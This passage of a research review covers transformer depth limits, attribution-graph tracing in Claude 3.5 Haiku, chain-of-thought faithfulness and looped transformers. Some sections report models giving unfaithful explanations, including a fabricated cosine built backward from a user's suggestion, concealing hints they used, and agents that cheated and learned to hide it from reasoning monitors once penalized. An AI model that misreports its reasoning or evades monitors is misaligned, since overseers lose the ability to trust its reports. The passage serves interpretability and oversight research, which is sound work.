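Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated what this means for real depths. Their construction handles sequences of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers and up to 440,000 with 80 layers, so each doubling of the length requires about four more layers. For deciding whether two points in a network are connected, 32 layers can handle up to 128 points and 80 layers up to 2.1 billion. These limits describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights. In their training experiments on sequences,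 the depth that models needed also grew roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length.

To combine updates in advance, the model has to represent what each group of updates would do to every possible starting state. For five cups this is a short list, but for a conversation about several people's plans and beliefs, it could be enormous. Some everyday tasks, though, are easier than the formula suggests. In a number-guessing game, the possible range depends only on the highest "higher than" hint and the lowest "lower than" hint, so the order of the hints doesn't matter and a model could collect them all at once.

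Current models still fail on long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on lists of updates to variables. The models did well when each update set a new value. When updates added to the current value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell with length and reached chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Inputs that long probably contain far more updates than the models have layers, so a limit of one update per layer can't fully explain the failures. The models may combine updates imperfectly, or make mistakes when they write out the steps.

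### Writing down the result

A model can also avoid the depth limit by writing an intermediate result as text. Once it has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", only one step remains, and the early layers that retrieve facts can start from Lennon's name. Biran and colleagues expect methods such as chain of thought to be far more effective than back-patching if the only goal is to answer such questions correctly. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that specialize in using the model's previous written step to produce the next one.

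However, a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while the residual stream it came from contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Adding written steps also helps less than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for the hardest of these tasks, the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought a "cop out" for ordinary inferences, such as working out the meaning of "bank", which people make without deliberate reasoning. They would rather change the architecture so that deep states feed back into earlier layers.

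### What a layer can check

Within one forward pass, a layer can check only results from earlier layers, at its own token or an earlier one. The copy suppression head in GPT-2 small meets this condition because it responds to a prediction made by earlier layers. So does adjacent-layer correction, in which each layer responds to the one directly before it.

Rechecking a result by recomputing it is harder. If a model retrieves the name of Lennon's spouse at layer 17, a later layer can confirm the name independently only if it has its own way of retrieving the fact, because the earlier layers can't run again. A late layer that detects a contradiction can lower the wrong answer's logit or raise another's, but it can't send the new information back to earlier layers.

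The deeper a result forms, the fewer layers remain to check it, and no layer checks the last layer's contribution before the model picks a token. Any later check has to start from text that already includes that token.

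## Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the limits of step-by-step explanations

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, as a person probably would, but that it also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Almost every prompt they traced had several such routes running in parallel. A sequence of steps may therefore be a poor description of the computation, whether it appears in a researcher's diagram or in the model's written reasoning.

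### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the tracing method in *Circuit Tracing*. The first step is to replace the model's MLPs, whose neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the MLPs with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one:

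a(k) = f(E(k) h(k))

imitated MLP output at layer l = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k. These features read through the matrix E(k) and write to layer l through the matrix D(k→l). The function f sets weak activations to zero.

The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs while keeping few features active. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%, and such errors can add up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder for it, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident.

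To get closer to the real model, they build a separate version for each prompt. They add "error nodes" that supply the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs, and they fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the real run. This version gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

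With attention and normalization fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of influences from earlier nodes:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the active features, to the candidate next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the parts that most influence the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then name the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into a diagram of a few labelled boxes.

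The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in that model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both then support "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The "Texas" features also raise the logit directly, and the "Dallas" features have direct positive links to "Austin" features, bypassing "Texas".

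Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but they had to activate the new features more strongly.

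The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state. It doesn't show how much of the normal support for "Austin" passes through that representation, because a strong enough "California" signal could outweigh the direct route. Measuring the shares would require blocking each route separately. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist on this prompt. Studies that classify each question as answered either by reasoning or by direct association may therefore separate the two too sharply.

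In a similar case, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One route starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports. The other starts from Jordan's name, raises the logit of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". Suppressing the starting features of either route greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other route. The two routes therefore contribute separately to the answer, without either checking the other.

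Some features in the Haiku graphs also oppose the likely output. In the Dallas case, a late feature lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word, whether or not it is correct. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features in late layers and suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence, though they are unsure of the features' exact role. Their explanation resembles the calibration explanation for the copy suppression head in GPT-2.

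### Adding 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1 to the tens. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found routes that work on different properties of the sum at the same time. One route estimates its size. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" feed a feature for adding numbers in those ranges, which activates one for "the sum is near 92". Another route combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. A further route has intermediate precision. The approximate size and the last digit together determine the answer, because 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

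The last-digit route itself takes more than one step, for a mathematical reason. Before f is applied, a feature that reads both numbers directly has an input of the form

u(first number) + v(second number) + constant

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one term for each number in a pair, and the feature is active when this input is positive. To detect every pair that adds up to 5, it has to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two pairs have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four terms appear in both. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be too, so the feature would also be active on a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup table features, since they work like a memorized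 addition table. The routes run in parallel, but each one contains steps that have to happen in order.

Suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 weakened the whole last-digit route but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the reverse effect. With the final 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. With the final 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The answer of 98 alone doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The survival of the size estimate when the last-digit route was weakened is stronger evidence against carrying, because in the school method the tens depend on the sum of the ones.

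Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for the sum and, after it answered 95, asked how it got there. The model replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for this answer contained the same features as before, with no sign of a carry. The researchers say the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding comes from whatever weights reduced the prediction error.

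### What the graphs leave out

The graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why an attention head moved it, because the method fixes the attention weights. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the matching of the two "Aunts", which directs attention to that name. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active at the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this gap makes the graphs essentially useless.

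Error nodes are another gap. They influence other nodes but have no inputs, so the trace ends there. On a request with scrambled capitalization and spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what led the model to refuse.

The graphs also include only active features. Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know what switched off the "can't answer" features, but the graph omits them once they are off. A study of revision can therefore miss a feature that was successfully overridden. Researchers can add inactive features by hand if they already suspect those features are involved.

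Grouping and pruning also involve choices. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A box labelled "say during" would therefore combine several narrower features that someone has to choose. On a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while milder pruning kept 236 and gave 0.87. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

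The interventions test the graphs only coarsely. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and report the layer range with the largest effect. They also hold the modified layers at fixed values, which guarantees that some effects inside that range will agree with the graph, so effects on the model's final output are more informative. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and in the real model. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged considerably over further layers.

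Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are therefore a selected sample, which probably favours computations simple enough to read and so is unlikely to exaggerate how many routes a typical answer involves.

### How a graph can hide cancelled and repeated writes

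An arrow in an attribution graph can combine effects that cancel. Its weight sums the source feature's effects across all the layers it writes to and all the routes through the attention heads. In the earlier example of erasure, a component added 3 to a logit and later heads removed 2.7. With the attention weights fixed, the heads' response is proportional to what they read, so the graph can combine both effects into one arrow of 0.3. Unlike direct logit attribution, the graph shows the net effect, but a reader would see only a weak feature and couldn't tell that the model wrote a strong signal and then removed most of it.

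A cross-layer transcoder can hide cancellation between MLPs in the same way, because a single feature can write a vector at one layer and a smaller vector in the opposite direction at the next. In models where one layer corrects the previous one, the graph could omit the interaction that Patrawala and colleagues measured.

A cross-layer transcoder also merges repeated writes. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1. Merging makes the graph much easier to read, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) presents it as an advantage, since the repeated features are conceptually the same computation.

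But in the Copenhagen case, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers, so the layers weren't just repeating themselves. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that if it also happens in the real model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism.

Pruning can also distort a balance of opposing effects. One version of the importance score ignores signs and ranks each input by its share of the sum of absolute values. Suppose a feature receives 10 from one node, −9.8 from another and 0.3 from a third. The third input supplies 60% of the net total of 0.5, but only 1.5% of the sum of absolute values, so pruning might remove it. A backup that becomes active only after an ablation won't appear in the graph, which describes a single run without ablations.

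*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that merging can also remove a real intermediate step. The work began as a one-week research sprint, in which the researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features had memorized the input combinations and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, removing the second layer's only neuron makes the answer impossible to compute.

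The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two consecutive layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.4. If two separate features made those writes, their lengths would add up to 2. Training therefore tends to favour early features that write to many layers, even where the real model computes something new in between.

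The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar activity across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B that used a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the direct support for the top token came from the first two layers. In graphs that used single-layer transcoders, it came from all depths. Different groups produced the two kinds of Gemma transcoder, so their training may explain part of the difference. A reader of the blog version objected that a missing step matters only if it makes the graph's predictions wrong on new inputs, which the researchers had not tested. That standard seems too lenient for judging whether a model computes an intermediate result, since a memorized table and a two-step calculation can agree on every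 input.

### Newer tracing methods

Researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, among them Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, have since rebuilt the method for smaller open models and reproduced many of the original findings. Their report describes the graphs as execution traces. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The transcoders break this geometry into separate lookup features. Both descriptions could fit the same computation, so the lookup table found in Haiku may be partly a product of the method.

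Several 2026 studies try to remove particular limits. *ADAG* (2026) traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, which avoids replacing the MLPs with a network that might work differently. It also groups and describes the nodes automatically. Other groups have extended the graphs to attention by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. Neuronpedia's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* announces a public tool for circuit tracing with attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of how models prepare for later words, still uses the standard method and notes that its exact direct effects leave out any influence on attention patterns.

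Some of the new work concerns written reasoning. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) draws graphs of what changes between a base model and its reasoning version, and treats these changes as interacting through the rest of the base model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for sentences in a chain of thought that don't match the computation that produced them. It traces selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence.

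### The case against reading a chain of thought as an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such mismatches are common and partly due to the transformer's design. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought depend on the text being a true account of the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 do.

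Barez and colleagues argue that a written explanation can follow at most one of the routes that lead to a transformer's answer, because the transformer processes information in many components at once while text presents one step after another. For 24 ÷ 3, some attention heads might recall the result as a fact while others use the multiplication table, but the model would probably write out only one method. As direct evidence, they cite a study of Llama 2 7B that found several parallel pathways producing the answer during step-by-step reasoning. They caution that such findings may not carry over to larger models.

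They also describe three ways in which written reasoning fails:

- **Rationalization.** Researchers rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions but never mentioned it in their reasoning. In later tests with an answer slipped into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.
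- **Silent correction.** A model may write that the longest side of a right triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 when it adds up the sides, without remarking on the change.
- **Shortcuts.** A model may reach the answer from memory or by pattern matching while it writes out a standard derivation. On hard competition problems, some models made nonsensical leaps and still gave the right solution.

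Silent correction is the closest of these to revision across layers, since a later pass recovers from a mistake in the text. But it doesn't show that the model detected the mistake. If the problem gives two sides of 5 and 12, the model can compute 13 again from the prompt without using the 16.

Barez and colleagues list Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 as a shortcut. The case is weaker evidence about chains of thought than it appears, because the model gave the account after the answer, so the account can't have helped produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes input to later passes.

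The argument from redundancy has a similar weakness. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a derivation of √144, the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues relate this to the Hydra effect, in which later layers make up for an ablated one. But the model has nothing to make up for if it can find √144 in a single pass. The experiment shows that the written step was unnecessary for an easy problem, but not whether such steps are necessary for problems too long for one pass.

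### When the written steps do the work

Barez and colleagues themselves present the main reply, which is that on hard tasks a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, making the text part of the computation. Suppose a problem requires 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before and can't be combined with others, and the model has 100 layers. A single pass isn't deep enough, so the model has to write down something it can use to continue the calculation in later passes.

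This is compatible with parallel computation inside each pass. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper also uses many brain cells at once, and couldn't describe what those cells do. The partial products on the page are still real intermediate results, because changing one would change the answer. The design argument therefore shows that the text can't describe everything that happens within a pass, but not that it misrepresents how one pass affects the next.

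The reply fits the evidence on where chain of thought helps. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which it helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, where steps tend to build on one another. The gain was often negligible for recalling facts.

In another example, Haiku changed course because of text it had already written. Lindsey and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked the model how to make one. The model spelled out the word piece by piece, without combining the pieces internally, and began to comply. Features for a harmful request became active only after it had written that it was describing how to make a bomb, and it refused at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers activated one of these features earlier, the model could refuse at once. Writing the word made the combined result available to later passes,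 although the graph didn't capture how attention contributed to the refusal.

Some models solve more problems when they produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer, so part of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from extra computation rather than from what the words say. Identical dots give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, so they don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Models trained on corrupted reasoning also sometimes perform about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, which is harder to explain. Even where some writing is necessary, the model may use the words that carry the result differently from how a reader would interpret them.

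Some parts of a text are also more necessary than others. A model may write ten steps, use three and add the rest because solutions usually look that way. Researchers can test whether the model uses a step by changing it. If they replace 13 with 16 in the triangle problem and the model's answer for the perimeter changes from 30 to 33, it used the written number. If it still answers 30, it got the number elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may also change because the input is odd.

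### False and incomplete explanations

An explanation can leave out most of a computation and still be true. Describing a sorting program as "compare neighbours and swap them if they are in the wrong order" leaves out the transistors, but it correctly predicts what happens when the input changes. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that includes the causally important factors and how they are related, but not necessarily every internal operation. Parallel computation therefore makes a chain of thought unfaithful only if the chain of thought omits paths that matter for the answer.

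In the table of Haiku cases, the first explanation is one a person might give for the model's answer, and the others summarize text the model wrote.

| Explanation | What tracing found | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin | A route through "Texas" and direct links from "Dallas" | True but incomplete |
| The square root of 0.64 is 0.8 | The model computed the square root of 64 | True at the level of written steps |
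| 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then add the tens | Separate routes for size and last digit | False about the carry |
| The cosine is 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 = 4 | The model worked back from a suggested answer of 4 | False about where 0.8 came from |

In the last case, the user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423 and mentioned having got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. Lindsey and colleagues found that it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the resulting 0.8 as the cosine. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its reasoning to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, Haiku gave the correct result whatever the user suggested.

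The school method of carrying the 1 is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, and the model's explanation is right that 6 and 9 determine the final 5. Assuming the graph hasn't missed a carry, the explanation is false only about how the model found the tens digit. Barez and colleagues classify such shortcuts as "lossy, not false", which fits the Dallas case better than this one.

An incomplete explanation can mislead as badly as a false one if it omits the factor that decides the answer. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not* (2026), trained a small Gemma model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning never mentioned a hint. Someone who read the reasoning would expect the model to do equally well without hints. By contrast, someone who knew only about the "Texas" route would correctly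 predict that replacing Texas with California changes the answer to Sacramento.

How complete an explanation must be also depends on its use. A monitor for harmful intent can work with a partial account, as long as the model writes down some of the relevant plan. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which written reasoning revealed that AI agents were cheating on their tasks. When training penalized suspicious reasoning, the agents learned to write harmless-looking text and kept cheating.

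## Models that run the same layers more than once

An ordinary transformer can return a late result to its early layers only by writing it out as text. A looped transformer repeats some of its layers, so whatever a late layer wrote on one pass is in the residual stream when the early layers run again. This lets the model revise an intermediate result repeatedly without producing text. Some researchers hope this will make models reason better, while others worry that it will leave less of the reasoning in readable text.

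### The loop as an algorithm

For each token, most looped designs carry out four steps:

1. Run the first layers once and keep their output, e.
2. Choose a starting state h(0), which can be e or, in some models, random numbers.
3. Apply a shared block of layers r times.
4. Run the last layers once on h(r) and convert the result to logits.

If S stands for the shared block, a simple loop computes

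h(i) = S(h(i−1))

and a loop that re-adds the input computes

h(i) = S(h(i−1), e)

The repeated layers use the same weights on every pass, but their contributions differ because the stream has changed between passes. Some models have no separate first or last layers.

The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeats a single layer. That model can give some tokens more passes than others, as machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in a September 2026 review of looped designs. After each pass, a small learned function outputs a halting probability for each token. The model adds up each token's probabilities across passes and stops processing the token once the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, a token gets three passes.

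Later models repeat a group of layers:

| Model | First layers | Shared block | Passes | Last layers | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 2 | 4 | adjustable, e.g. 32 | 2 | 132 |
| Ouro 2.6B (2025) | none | 48 | 4 | none | 192 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 (2026) | none | 22 | 2 | none | 44 |

At the start of each pass, Huginn joins the processed input from its first layers to the current state, and a learned matrix reduces the combined vector to the width of the stream. The number of passes varied at random during training, so the user can choose it later. Accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag levels off after about eight passes, but accuracy on GSM8K and programming problems improves with more.

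Ouro and Nanbeige do not re-add the input. Nanbeige's developers chose two passes because a third brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable.

Looping through 22 layers twice requires storing half as many weights as running 44 different layers, but takes about the same amount of arithmetic. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. That range is hard to reconcile with the most careful comparison Raschka describes, a September 2026 study called SMELT. It matched looped and ordinary models on computation per token, number of parameters and memory for attention, and estimated that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach a given loss by 6.8–18%.

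The extra passes also seem to help a model use information rather than store it. In another study that Raschka summarizes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics.

Looping does not remove the one-way constraint. Nanbeige stores separate attention keys and values for each pass, so the first pass at a new token reads only what the first pass produced at earlier tokens. It cannot use a result that formed on the second pass at the previous token. Looping adds layers of computation, but a chain of updates that each need another layer can still require more layers than the model has. When the developers let both passes share one set of keys and values, the model performed worse.

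### What makes a loop settle

If a model keeps applying the same block, its state may settle, drift or grow without limit. To see what decides this, suppose the stream is a single number and the shared block has two layers. Layer A adds 3, which stands for the re-added input. Layer B then subtracts half of whatever the stream contains. One pass computes

h(i) = (h(i−1) + 3) / 2 = 0.5 × h(i−1) + 1.5

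Starting from 0, the stream develops like this:

| Pass | After layer A | After layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 2.81 |
| After many passes | 6 | 3 |

The value 3 is a fixed point, because 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 is again 3. If the stream starts at 10 instead, it falls to 6.5, 4.75 and 3.88 and approaches 3. In general, a loop that computes a × h + b settles at b / (1 − a) if a lies between −1 and 1. With a = 1, the stream grows by b on every pass, and with a = 1.1, it grows by a larger amount each time.

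When a loop settles, its final value doesn't depend on its starting state, so the input affects that value only if it is re-added on each pass. Without the 3, the loop would compute 0.5 × h, and h would shrink to 0 whatever the prompt was. If layer A added 4 instead of 3, the stream would settle at 4.

The settled loop also shows why opposing contributions need not be corrections. On every pass, layer A adds 3 and layer B removes 3. As long as nothing rescales the stream itself, all the changes in one pass must cancel, because the stream ends each pass where it began. The two contributions have a cosine similarity of −1, although neither layer has made or repaired an error.

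### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. They ran 256 GSM8K problems through four models: Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, Parcae 770M, and a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one. For each layer, they measured how far the stream on each pass was from its state on pass 128.

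In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, the distance between the stream and its state at pass 128 quickly fell to almost nothing. In Ouro, the stream kept drifting. This distance must be zero at pass 128 in any model, so only an early fall is evidence that the stream has settled. A few tokens in the stable models behaved differently, for example by circling between states.

A settled block still changes the stream from layer to layer, as in the example that alternates between 6 and 3. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the block repeats the same cycle of states on every pass. Attention settles too, because a layer with the same weights and almost the same input produces almost the same queries and keys. Over eight passes, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. This held even in Ouro, whose attention didn't begin to change noticeably until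 later.

To explain the difference, Blayney and colleagues write one pass as

h(i+1) = A h(i) + B e + R(h(i), e)

where A is a matrix that carries over the old state, B is a matrix that brings in the input, and R covers the nonlinear work of the layers. If R is left out, the loop settles only when the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. This is the same condition as for a in the one-number example.

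Without re-added input, A copies the old state, so its spectral radius is 1. When a model re-adds the input, a learned matrix combines it with the old state. The researchers prove that in very wide models with the usual random starting weights, the part of this matrix that acts on the old state has a spectral radius below 1. The radius was still below 1 after training in the converted Llama (0.48) and two similar models (0.45 and 0.52). At 0.48, ten passes would shrink the carried-over state to less than a thousandth of its original size if the layers did not write it again.

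These models therefore erase much of the old state by design, whether or not that state was correct. But the equation leaves out most of what the layers do, and it does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the stream itself.

The researchers also compared untrained 12-layer models, in which any stability must come from the architecture. Most designs settled when the input was re-added, but none did without it. One design without re-added input appeared to settle because the cosine similarity between its states on successive passes was close to 1, but this was only because its residual stream vector had grown so long that each new contribution barely changed its direction. Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps was unstable even with re-added input, so the lack of re-added input isn't the only reason Ouro drifts.

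### Each pass resembles a whole model

An ordinary transformer goes through stages as depth increases, from combining nearby tokens to refining the prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models tend to repeat a similar sequence of stages on every pass. Among other things, they measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (equal weight on all). When they plotted this measure against each layer's position in the repeated block, the curves for successive passes nearly coincided.

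Ouro's profile resembled that of ordinary Llama models, although its developers had trained it with loops from the start. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with only one pass. In the converted Llama, the separate first and last layers handled the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of, and they attribute this difference to its frequent rescaling of the residual stream.

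On multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of logit lens readouts generally rose toward the end of a pass. In Ouro, it fell for a few layers at the start of the next pass and then recovered. Ouro has no separate last layers, so the end of its block has to put the stream into a form the readout can use. The early layers of the next pass seem to convert it back into a form they can use, so the temporary drop looks more like a change of format than a revision of the answer. In Huginn, trained classifiers extracted the right answer with increasing accuracy over roughly the first ten passes, which is better evidence that repetition improves an intermediate result.

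The stable and unstable models differed most when they ran for more passes than in training. The converted Llama kept repeating the same stages, while Ouro drifted away from them. In earlier tests, extra passes made Ouro's answers worse, while Huginn's stayed as good or improved.

These models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues also varied stability alone. They trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number replaced the matrix A. The models ran eight passes on average and at most 16 during training, and up to 128 during testing. The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

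With the number set to 0.25, perplexity and the stages stayed steady far beyond 16 passes. With it set to 1, the stream kept growing, the stages drifted and perplexity rose. This is good evidence that stability causes the steady behaviour, at least in a small model.

Stability also limits how much a loop can revise. Once the state has settled, another pass gives the same result, including any mistake. The researchers say it is unclear whether settling is desirable for reasoning or restricts it.

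### Re-running layers in finished models

If the middle layers of an ordinary model refine a prediction, running them again might refine it further, even though the model was not trained with repeated layers. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 without changing any weights.

Researchers tested plain repetition in Gemma 2 2B by making the model run a range of its layers three times. They tried every possible range on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Every version scored lower than the original model, and some were close to guessing. The researchers suspect that repetition moves the stream to values the layers can't handle.

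They therefore averaged the state after each repetition with all the earlier ones, including the state after the normal single pass:

averaged state after t repetitions = (h(0) + h(1) + … + h(t)) / (t + 1)

Here h(0) is the state after the normal pass. The best range was again found on WinoGrande and lay about 40–60% of the way through each model. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were small:

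| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC Easy | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC Challenge | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | +0.98 | +0.06 | not reported |
| HellaSwag | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

Ten of the 12 Gemma results improved, and Lys and colleagues call the gains modest but consistent. However, each gain is smaller than its standard error, and WinoGrande was also the test used to choose the layers. Both versions were tested on the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would measure the gains more precisely. Random noise of the same size usually gave slightly worse results than repetition, so the direction of the change may matter.

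These results give little support to the iterative inference hypothesis. If the middle layers applied a general improvement step, simply repeating them should have helped at least somewhere. The results fit better with the view that each layer depends on receiving the stream in a particular state. Sun and colleagues' experiments also suggested this, since repeating one layer harmed performance.

### Writing later results back

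Instead of running layers again on their own output, a model can feed part of a late result into an earlier layer. Recirculation, which Mozer and other researchers introduced in 2026, adds the stream from a deep layer to the stream at an earlier one. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, point out that the deep stream still contains most of what the earlier layer already has. Their method, ReFlux, returns only the difference:

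Δ = stream at the deep layer − stream at the earlier layer

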